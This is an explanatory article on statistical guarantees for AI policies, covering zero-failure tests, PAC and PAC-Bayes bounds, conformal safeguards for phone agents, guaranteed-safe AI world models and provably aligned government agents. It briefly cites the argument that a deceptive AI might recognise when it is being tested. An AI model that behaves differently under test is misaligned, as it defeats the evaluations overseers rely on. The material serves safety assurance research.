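# What probabilistic guarantee on an AI policy should count as acceptable?

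## What does a probabilistic guarantee on an AI policy say?

In machine learning, a *policy* is the trained rule a system uses to turn situations into outputs or actions. A probabilistic guarantee on a policy is a statement, made with a certain confidence, that the system fails no more often than a certain rate. For example, a tester might state with 95% confidence that an assistant gives a wrong answer to at most one question in a thousand. Testers cannot try every sentence a user might type into a language model, or every street scene a self-driving car might meet, so they try a sample and use the results to bound the system's failure rate.

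Three traditions produce guarantees of this form. In machine-learning theory, researchers prove "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, under which a learned rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In acceptance sampling, inspectors examine a sample from a lot (a batch of manufactured goods) and accept or reject the whole lot based on the number of defects they find. In reliability demonstration testing, engineers run a device or program under realistic conditions until it has run long enough, with few or no failures, to support a claim about its failure rate.

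### The terms, with an example

An assistant that answers questions about medicine doses is a realistic enough example. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT.

A *demand* is one occasion on which the policy has to act, in this case one question. A *failure* is an output that breaks a criterion the testers wrote down before the test, for instance that the recommended dose must be within the range a standard reference work gives for that patient. The criterion has to settle awkward cases, such as whether the reply "ask your pharmacist" is a failure, since it does no direct harm but doesn't answer the question. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also distinguishes the failure from the *oracle*, the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred. If a pharmacist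 reviews the assistant's answers, that review is the oracle, and the pharmacist may miss a wrong answer.

The *failure probability*, p, is the unknown chance that the policy fails on a random demand from its actual use. "Actual use" is where the *operational profile* comes in: the distribution of demands that the policy meets, or in other words which questions people ask and how often. If P(x) is the share of demand x in the profile and F(x) is the chance that the policy fails on x, then

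p = Σ P(x) · F(x), summed over all demands x.

So p depends on the users as well as on the software. Suppose the assistant fails on 0.1% of questions about patients with healthy kidneys and on 4% of questions about patients with kidney disease. If 5% of the questions concern kidney disease, p is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%. On a geriatric ward where 60% of the questions concern kidney disease, the same assistant has a p of about 2.4%. Because p is an average, it can be low even if the assistant fails often for a small group of patients.

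Those figures are made up, but *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four chatbots' answers about the medication lists of 100 elderly patients. Three of the chatbots gave worse answers for patients with poorer kidney function, and one of those three also gave worse answers for patients taking more medicines. The answers date from October 2024, so the scores can't be used to judge current systems.

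Counting the faults in a system does not yield p either. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each came up on average about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that comes up every five years lowers it by 0.2.

The guarantee also needs a *tolerance*, ε, which is the largest failure probability that the people responsible will accept. Its *confidence*, 1 − δ, is how often the test procedure would give a true bound if testers repeated it many times, so δ is the rate of false assurance they permit. The full guarantee is that p ≤ ε with confidence 1 − δ. Someone has to choose every part of it except p, which nobody chooses directly. Those choices include the failure criterion and the profile.

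### How many clean tests a tolerance requires

The simplest way to support such a claim is a *zero-failure test*. The tester draws n demands at random from the operational profile, and the policy passes only if it fails on none of them. If the demands are independent and the policy stays the same throughout, its probability of passing is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability of failing on any one demand.

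Now suppose that the policy is worse than the tolerance, so that p is greater than ε. It may still pass by luck, with a chance below (1 − ε)ⁿ. To hold that chance to δ or less, the tester needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln(δ). Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

For a tolerance of 1% and a confidence of 95%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the dose assistant has to answer 299 questions without a failure.

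| Tolerance (ε) | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while making the tolerance ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

At 95% confidence, the number of clean tests needed is about 3/ε for small ε, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − ε is about −ε. So n clean tests support an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability, a result known as the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety specialists, medical authors were discussing the rule by 1975, and drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Probability of adverse events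 that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has performed 60 operations without complications can rule out, at 95% confidence, only complication rates above about 5%.

The zero-failure test is hard even for good systems. An assistant with a true failure probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% tolerance, gets through 299 questions without a failure only 74% of the time. (Industrial inspectors plot the chance of passing against the true defect rate in an operating characteristic curve.) A tester can instead allow some failures and calculate an upper bound from the number observed. In an invented example from Zhao, an operator will accept a customer-support chatbot only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper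 bound of 2.9%, so the operator should not accept the chatbot on this evidence, although its true failure probability may well be below 2.5%. A larger test might show whether it is.

The formula also applies only to a single test. A developer who fails, draws fresh questions and tries again gets another chance at a lucky pass, and a policy just over the 1% tolerance will pass at least one of 14 attempts about half the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that lets developers check the bound after every result and stop testing when it is low enough. The bound remains valid whenever they stop, but it covers a narrower event than p does. It limits the chance that the next output contains a *kind* of failure that nobody has yet seen.

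### What the 95% refers to

The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals, insisted that their percentage describes a long series of intervals, not any single one, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. So a pass on the 299-question test does not mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant is within the tolerance.

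An example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose developers submit 1,000 dose assistants to the test, of which 900 have a failure probability of 1.1%, slightly too high, and 100 have a failure probability of 0.1%. About 33 of the bad assistants will pass by luck, along with about 74 of the good ones. About 107 assistants will then hold a certificate that states "95% confidence", and about three in ten of those certificates will be false. If all 1,000 assistants had been bad, every certificate would be false. The test worked as designed in both cases, since fewer than 5% of the bad assistants passed. The share of *passing* assistants that are bad depends on what developers submit, which the test doesn't measure.

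The misreading is common among people with statistical training. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that even researchers studying other people's understanding of statistics had given loose versions of the misreading as the correct answer.

A Bayesian statement attaches a probability to the particular system, such as a 95% probability that p lies below some value, given the test results and the assessor's earlier beliefs. The assessor must first express those beliefs as a probability distribution over p, called a prior. Assessors with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same tests.

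*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a medical example that shows how different the two readings can be. Radiologists try a new contrast agent on 167 patients and see no serious reactions. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8%. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gets almost the same bound, 3/168. This similarity may be one reason why people confuse the two readings. But the older agent was known to cause a serious reaction in only 0.15% of patients. A Bayesian who builds a prior around that record gets 0.11% from the same 167 patients, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. Winkler and colleagues prefer this answer because it uses everything the radiologists know. However, a sceptic can dispute it while accepting every test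 result, and a developer with a favourable view of its own product has an obvious interest in the choice of prior.

### Per request, per user-year, per hour

A failure rate can be stated per question, per user-year or per hour of operation, and changing the denominator changes the guarantee even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose the dose assistant fails on 0.1% of questions. Someone who asks it 100 questions in a year has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, chance of seeing no failures, so the probability of at least one failure per user-year is about 9.5%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expression, (1 − p) raised to the number of demands, for the reliability of AI agents over a run of tasks. If the service handles 10,000 questions an hour, it produces about ten failures an hour.

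The number of tests a developer needs also depends on the denominator. A tolerance of 1% per question takes 299 tests without a failure. If the 1% applies to a user-year of 100 questions, the failure probability per question must be no more than about 0.01%, and the developer needs about 29,800 tests without a failure. A reader who sees "at most 1%" without a denominator cannot tell which of these two sets of tests the developer has run.

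The mathematics changes slightly for claims per unit of time. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, drug-safety analysts use the binomial distribution when they count patients and the Poisson distribution when they count patient-years. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is below λ requires about 3/λ hours without a failure. This is the rule of three again, with hours in place of questions.

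Converting a failure rate from one denominator to another is safe only if failures are spread evenly and independently over users, and often they are not. A patient with failing kidneys may ask much the same question every week and get much the same wrong answer. Fewer people then experience a failure than the formula predicts, and those who do experience it repeatedly. OpenAI's figures on a different phenomenon, signs of mental distress among ChatGPT's users, give an idea of how much per-user and per-message rates can differ. They were published in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). According to the German news site heise online, in *ChatGPT: OpenAI improves responses to sensitive questions*, signs of problems such as psychosis or mania appeared among about 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. The per-message rate would meet a limit of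 0.05%, but the per-user rate would exceed it.

The right denominator depends on who is using the guarantee. A hospital that buys the assistant may care about wrong doses per patient. A regulator may care about the total number of failures. If 40 million people each asked one question a day and the assistant failed on one question in 10,000, it would fail 4,000 people a day.

### Rules without a number

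The zero-failure formula turns a tolerance and a confidence level into a number of tests. It doesn't help in choosing those two values, and neither do the main rules for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) examines the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. All three rely on a notion of acceptable risk, but none gives a number for it. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the number before testing starts.

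These papers use some Greek letters differently from the formulas above. Levy and Perl write δ for the tolerated failure rate (ε above) and α for the statistical error (δ above). Their ε is a set of inputs, the range of variation within which the system has to behave properly. It is closest to the operational profile above, although a profile also includes how often each input occurs. Li and colleagues use ε for a tolerance, as above, and α for the permitted error.

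Technical standards don't set the threshold either. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* that ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for the quality of AI systems, still requires its users to supply their own metrics and thresholds. They tried out a method for doing so on two commercial systems, with thresholds taken from business requirements. One system estimates the free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs, and its estimate had to fall within an expert's range on at least 70% of the images. The other detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of the fraudulent transactions.

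## What do guarantees from machine-learning theory promise?

The phrase "probably approximately correct" goes back to a definition of learning that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner has a collection of candidate rules, H, called a *hypothesis class*. The learner sees n examples, each a situation paired with the correct output, and picks a rule from H. The examples are independent draws from a single distribution, which the learner doesn't know. A rule's error is the chance that it gives the wrong output on a further draw from that distribution, so it corresponds to a policy's failure probability, p.

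The class H is PAC-learnable if some learning procedure works for any ε and δ above zero and any distribution. Given enough examples, the procedure must, with probability at least 1 − δ, pick a rule with an error of at most ε. The ε allows for situations too rare to turn up among the examples, and the δ allows for an unrepresentative sample. Valiant also required the procedure to finish in a reasonable time.

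### The price of choosing a rule after seeing the data

For a finite class H, a short argument gives the number of examples needed. Suppose that H contains at least one perfect rule, and that the learner picks any rule that makes no mistakes on the n examples. The learner could still pick a bad rule, with an error above ε, that happened to get all n examples right.

A single bad rule gets through n examples without a mistake with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. The chance that at least one of them gets through is no more than the sum of their separate chances, |H| · e^(−εn). Holding this to δ or less and solving for n gives

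n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If H contains only one rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula gives about 3/ε examples at 95% confidence, as in the zero-failure test. The ln|H| term accounts for choosing the rule after seeing the data, since each extra candidate is another chance for a bad rule to fit every example.

Choosing from a small class requires only modestly more test questions. If a developer writes 50 prompts for the dose assistant, tries them all on the same questions and keeps one that makes no mistakes, a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence takes 691 questions, compared with 299 for a single prompt.

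A neural network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 128 billion bits, so its class contains 2 to the power of 128 billion rules, and ln|H| is about 8.9 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.001, the formula requires about 90 trillion examples. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 5% to one in a billion adds fewer than 18,000 examples to that total.

Training sets are often much smaller than that. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20 training tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. For 8 billion parameters that is 160 billion tokens. Even under the false assumptions that the tokens are independent examples and that the model predicts every one of them correctly, the formula gives an ε of about 55%. Treating whole documents as the examples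 makes independence more plausible, but Finzi and colleagues note that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The bound then exceeds 100%, which theorists call *vacuous* because it would be true of any model.

A vacuous bound isn't evidence that a model is bad. The bound has to hold for even the worst rule in H that fits the data, and real training procedures seem to avoid most of the bad rules.

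### One finished policy, fresh questions

A finished model is much easier to test. If the developers fixed the model before anyone drew the test questions, the class contains a single rule, and the number of parameters no longer affects the number of examples needed. Whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 8 trillion, 2,995 answers without an error support a tolerance of 0.1% at 95% confidence. The bound for the whole class requires about 30 billion times as many examples.

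A bound on a learning procedure needs no separate test data and covers whatever rule the procedure picks, whereas a bound from a test covers only the policy tested, so a fine-tuned version needs a new test. Test questions can be reused only if nobody has used them to choose between versions. A developer who fixes the failures and reruns the same questions is again choosing from a class, and is in a worse position than the developer with 50 prompts because the fixes depended on the answers.

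For someone deciding whether to deploy a particular policy, a test on held-out examples is nearly always better evidence than a learning bound. Learning bounds are more useful for explaining why good performance in training carries over to new data, or when examples are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

### Two bounds on the same test

Even for a fixed policy, the number of tests depends on which inequality the tester uses. Many results in learning theory rest on one that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their true average exceeds the observed average by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With no failures observed, ruling out a failure probability of ε means setting t = ε, which gives

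n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

The exact binomial calculation, which gave the zero-failure formula, needs far fewer tests:

| Tolerance (ε) | Clean tests by Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence | Clean tests by the exact bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 29 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,497,867 | 2,995 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the required sample size by a hundred under Hoeffding's inequality and by ten under the exact binomial bound. Hoeffding's requirement grows faster because this form of the inequality has to hold even for results that vary as much as a fair coin toss, and rare failures vary much less. However, the inequality also covers graded results, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of an answer, which the binomial bound does not.

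So a developer who quotes 1.5 million tests as the cost of a 0.1% guarantee has chosen a blunt tool.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for robots

*PAC-Bayes* bounds reduce the penalty for choosing from a large class of policies. Before seeing any data, the designer chooses a probability distribution over the candidate policies, called the prior. After seeing the data, the designer chooses a new distribution, the posterior, and the robot draws its policy from it. The penalty then depends on how much the posterior differs from the prior, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

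Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this to robots that have to act in places they have never seen. They assume that environments, such as rooms with obstacles, are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and that the designer can compute the cost of any policy in each of N training environments. If a collision costs 1 and a clear run costs 0, the average cost is a failure rate per run. With probability at least 1 − δ,

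true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)].

Unlike the Bayesian calculation about the contrast agent, a PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior the designer fixed before seeing the data. A bad prior only makes the bound looser.

In their simulation, a wheeled robot with a depth sensor drove among 20 to 40 cylinders, using one of 50 simple steering policies. With 100 training environments, Majumdar and colleagues could guarantee a success rate of 82.2% at 99% confidence. They then ran the policy in 100,000 further environments and measured about 91.3%. With 10,000 training environments the bound on the collision rate fell to 9.6%, against a measured 8.3%. (They computed these bounds with a sharper version of the inequality. The version above could add as much as 24 percentage points to the training failure rate in the case of 100 environments.)

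These bounds are tight, but the policies they cover are mediocre. If a robot hits something in 8% of its runs, no theorem can certify a collision rate of 0.1%.

The same method gave a small drone a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, based on 1,000 simulated environments. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result fits the guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to confirm it, since at 95% confidence they can't rule out a failure rate of 25%.

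Majumdar and colleagues also offer a version for robots that will meet different conditions from those in training. The designer must set a limit in advance on the KL divergence between the training and deployment distributions. In their example, the obstacles were larger in the test than in training. With 5,000 training environments, the method guaranteed 80.3% success, and the robot achieved about 91.8%. The guarantee holds for every change within the limit, but choosing the limit requires knowledge about the deployment that the training data don't contain.

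### What the bounds for language models cover

A related bound replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the prior probability the designer assigns to rule h. If the designer assigns more probability to rules with short descriptions, this term becomes roughly the model's size after compression. A model with billions of parameters may therefore have a useful bound if it compresses well.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) used extreme compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including some with nearly a billion parameters. The compressed models wrote poor text, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) acknowledges. The later paper counts tokens instead of documents as data points, which allows less severe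 compression and extends non-vacuous bounds to LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use.

These bounds limit the model's average loss per token, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the actual next token of real text. Loss is measured in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. In a typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through, the loss on the training data is about 2 nats per token, and the bound allows for another 1.8 on new text. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. The bound is informative because guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would mean choosing among all 50,000.

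*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) has since given tighter bounds for models with a billion parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training samples, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which of them the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting point and the list of selections can reproduce the finished student, so the list serves as its compressed description. For models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, the list takes about one bit per parameter. The worked case from Finzi and colleagues assumes three bits per parameter, and reducing that to one would cut the largest term from about 1.2 nats to 0.4. If the description keeps growing more slowly than the model, the guaranteed gap between training and test loss will shrink towards zero as models grow.

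These results have two weaknesses as safety guarantees. First, the bound applies to the compressed model and, according to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025), may not hold for the original. In the work of Qiu and colleagues, the bound covers the student model. More seriously, average loss per token isn't a failure rate. A 200-token answer that recommends a tenfold overdose may differ from the correct answer by a single token, and a model can predict text very well on average while getting that token wrong.

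Bounds on the choice of a prompt come closer to what a deployer wants, because they can use a pass-or-fail criterion. But they can require many examples because there are so many possible prompts. For prompts of 100 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, a developer who gives them all equal prior probability needs about 108,000 clean examples for a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors, which tighten the bound if they put enough probability on the prompts that turn out to work.

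### Tuning a safeguard to a chosen risk

Another group of methods leaves the model unchanged and adjusts a safeguard around it. The dose assistant might rate its own confidence and decline to answer below some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but increases refusals, so the developer wants the lowest threshold that keeps wrong answers within the tolerance.

For each candidate threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the tolerance (α in the paper, ε here). The developer runs the model on calibration data, which must be independent draws from the distribution the model will face, and keeps the thresholds for which the test rejects the hypothesis. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the simplest version divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds and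 a tolerance of 1% at 95% confidence, a threshold with no wrong answers needs 597 calibration questions to pass, compared with 299 if it were the only one tested. If the developer orders the thresholds beforehand from most to least promising, tests them in that order, and stops at the first that fails, δ doesn't have to be divided.

The result has the same form as a PAC guarantee. When the calibration data contain no failures, the test that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend reduces to (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it gives a tighter bound than the cruder inequality. For a program that labels objects in photographs, they could certify a threshold at which, on average, at most 10% of the labels are wrong. The method may also certify no threshold.

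Since the guarantee covers only the risk that the developer has defined, an assistant that declines every question meets any tolerance for wrong answers.

*Conformal risk control* gives a weaker promise in return for fewer examples. It limits the average risk and has no δ. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it for agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A separate model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes. The phone carries out actions that score below a threshold, while the others go to a further model that may ask the user to confirm, make the agent reconsider or abort the task. To set the threshold, the developers take n proposed actions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. They choose the highest threshold for which

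(harmful actions carried out + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the harm budget that the user has chosen. With a budget of 1% and 999 calibration actions, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful ones.

The proof assumes that the calibration actions and the next action are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Actions within one task depend on each other, so Feng and colleagues split their data by task segments to reduce the problem. They report that their system met its risk target in tests that included a new set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks.

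With a budget of 1%, 99 calibration actions can be enough to satisfy the formula, about a third of the 299 tests behind a 95% guarantee. Fewer are needed because the formula averages over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. A threshold that lets through harmful actions 2% of the time has about a 14% chance of letting none through in 99 calibration actions, and the user of a phone with that threshold faces twice the budgeted risk.

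Feng and colleagues describe a budget of 1% as meaning that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but their formula divides the harmful actions carried out by all the actions proposed, including those the phone blocks. If the phone blocks half of the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful without exceeding the budget.

Just as the dose assistant's average can hide its failures on kidney patients, an average over all the fields an agent fills in can hide failures in a rare but dangerous one. When an agent sends an email, for example, an outsider's text may legitimately influence the body but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each type of field, which means someone has to choose several budgets instead of one. Across two sets of agent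 tests and six language models, this method kept to the separate budgets more consistently than the alternatives tested.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to policies that are still improving. It uses calibration data to limit how much more likely a new policy can be than an older, safe one to take any given action. The method assumes that the older policy's risk is already within the budget, so the guarantee for that policy has to come from another method.

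### Guarantees relative to a world model

All the guarantees discussed so far depend on data that resemble the policy's future use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone will not be enough for very capable systems, since users may attack a system and a deceptive system might recognise when it is being tested. They propose three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

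The world model lets the guarantee cover outcomes as well as outputs. A test can show that the dose assistant rarely gives a dose outside the range in a reference book, but a claim about how many patients are harmed also requires a model of what patients do with the answers.

Their criticism of testing includes an example that overstates what testing shows. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Such a record gives only 63% confidence that the rate is that low. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is about three failures per million miles.

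The weak point of a verifier's guarantee is the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety they could provide, from learned black-box simulators, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. They also show that if the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 0.1% per step and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

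Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. First, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Second, if an AI could carry out elaborate dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. The first reply is persuasive. The second shows only that the AI might have such a model, and people would still need one they could inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may have to be less accurate if people are to interpret it.

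The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme on this approach since 2024. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI progressed faster than the programme's designers had expected, and the agency dropped plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Proof is more promising for software than for society, because engineers can describe what a program does far more precisely than anyone can describe how people will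 respond to it.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask whether one could prove in advance that an AI system making public decisions, such as setting tax rates, would serve the people affected.

A *social Markov decision process* is a model of how society changes in response to an agent's actions. At each step, society is in some state s, which covers the condition of every person and their surroundings. The agent picks an action a, and society moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). Each person i assigns the new state a utility, uᵢ(s′), between a fixed minimum and maximum. A *social welfare function* combines these utilities into a single number. It can be their ordinary average, as a utilitarian would want, or another kind of mean that gives more weight to people who are badly off.

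The agent gives later welfare less weight by multiplying welfare t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The long-run welfare of a policy from a given state, W, is the expected sum of this discounted welfare over all future steps. Under this definition, an agent is perfectly aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise W.

A policy is *δ-ε probably approximately aligned* if, in any given state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

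W(policy) ≥ W(best possible policy) − ε.

The letters are the same as in a PAC guarantee, but ε is now the amount of welfare that the policy may lose compared with the best policy. A society could lose that amount through many small mistakes or one large one. The δ limits the probability that the guarantee fails because the agent happened to sample unrepresentative citizens or possible futures.

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities p, so it plans with an approximate world model, p̂. The main theorem states that a probably approximately aligned policy exists, and that a computer could in principle run it, if for every state and action

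KL(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²),

where ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values of W.

Suppose that society will accept a loss of a tenth of the welfare range and that γ is 0.95, so that welfare 14 steps ahead counts about half as much as welfare now. Then ε²/ΔW² is 0.01 and (1 − γ)⁴ is 0.00000625. The limit on the divergence is 0.01 × 0.00000625 / 8, or about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

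This condition is strict. If an action leads to a recession with a true probability of exactly 50%, and we ignore everything else about the future, the world model would have to put the probability between 49.994% and 50.006%. Distinguishing a model at the edge of that range from the truth would take hundreds of millions of observations of the same action in the same state, whereas a government, for example, sets its budget only once a year. Looking further ahead makes the condition even stricter, and with γ = 0.99 the limit is 625 times lower. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a better proof might relax it.

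Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove the theorem by constructing a planner, adapted from an existing method called *sparse sampling*. For each available action, the planner uses the world model to generate a number of possible next states, and a random group of citizens rates them. It repeats this process from each generated state, down to a fixed depth. It then works back through the tree, assuming the best action at each point, and takes the action with the highest estimated welfare. They call the policy "computable" because the amount of work doesn't depend on how many states society could be in.

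The method is far from practical. In the example above, even with a perfect world model and only two actions to choose from, the theorem's settings require a tree at least 144 steps deep. At every branching point, citizens would have to rate more than 7 billion generated states for each action. In a country of 10 million people with a utilitarian welfare function, over 99.9% of the population would have to do the rating. The guarantee also excludes the welfare function that measures a society by its worst-off member, because a sample of citizens may miss that person.

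Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such a policy is unlikely to be the main tool for making social decisions. They propose a weaker guarantee that could be added to any other policy, including one built on a language model. A policy is *δ-ω-safe* if, in any given state, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every action it might take leads to states from which the best possible policy could still achieve an expected long-run welfare of at least ω. A safe policy may still make bad decisions, but it shouldn't lead society to a state from which no policy could recover.

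To make a policy safe, the planner estimates the long-run welfare of each action and blocks the action unless the estimate exceeds

γω + U_max + a safety margin.

U_max is the highest welfare possible in one step. The planner includes it so that an action can't qualify merely because it brings a large immediate benefit before a disaster. The margin covers errors in the world model, the limited number of citizens and generated futures, and the limited depth of the tree. The original policy then chooses among the remaining actions with the same relative probabilities as before. If none remains, it stops acting.

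This method works in theory with a world model of any quality, but a poor model widens the margin. Suppose γ is again 0.95 and welfare in one step runs from 0 to 1, so that long-run welfare runs from 0 to 20. A divergence of 0.001, equivalent to an error of about two percentage points on an even chance of recession, adds nearly 18 to the margin. The planner could then approve actions only for an ω below about 1.2 out of 20, which would offer little protection. Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that an inaccurate model will eventually make the policy refuse every action, but note that, with high probability, society is not in a destructive state when the agent stops. Their guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards, when a country without a budget could soon get into trouble.

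Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that nobody can measure the accuracy of a world model exactly without knowing the true dynamics, so users would have to rely on a cautious estimate. The proofs also require a fixed population with fixed preferences. They say this assumption is open to challenge and that it isn't clear how to model changing preferences. This is a serious limitation for an agent that plans over decades, during which people are born, die and change their minds, partly because of what the government does. Citizens must also be able to judge complete states of society, which no voter has ever had to do.

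### The numbers that theory leaves open

Like the zero-failure formula, these theorems don't help anyone choose a tolerance ε or a confidence level, because a PAC bound is as valid for ε = 30% as for ε = 0.001%.

Researchers generally pick the numbers they need for their experiments. Majumdar and colleagues set δ at 1% for their robots. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value and leave both δ and the tolerance to "the user". Feng and colleagues use 1% as an example of a harm budget, which a phone's owner may change. These defaults are reasonable for a demonstration, but the proofs don't connect them to the harm a failure would do. The user who sets the budget may also not be the person at risk, for example when an agent sends someone else's private photographs to the wrong recipient.

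Research on world models goes furthest in treating the choice as a public one. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally determined by "collective deliberation", but they don't propose values. Ammann lists the question among the programme's open problems and wants research on how people affected by a system could deliberate over acceptable risks and how to combine their preferences when they disagree.

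## How does industry decide whether to accept a lot?

Buyers of manufactured goods have to set these numbers because they must accept or return each shipment. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out tables of how many items inspectors should examine and how many defects they should allow. The Second World War led to wider use of the method. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that an army tests only a sample of its bullets because firing every one would leave none to ship, and testing none could mean discovering the faulty ones in battle.

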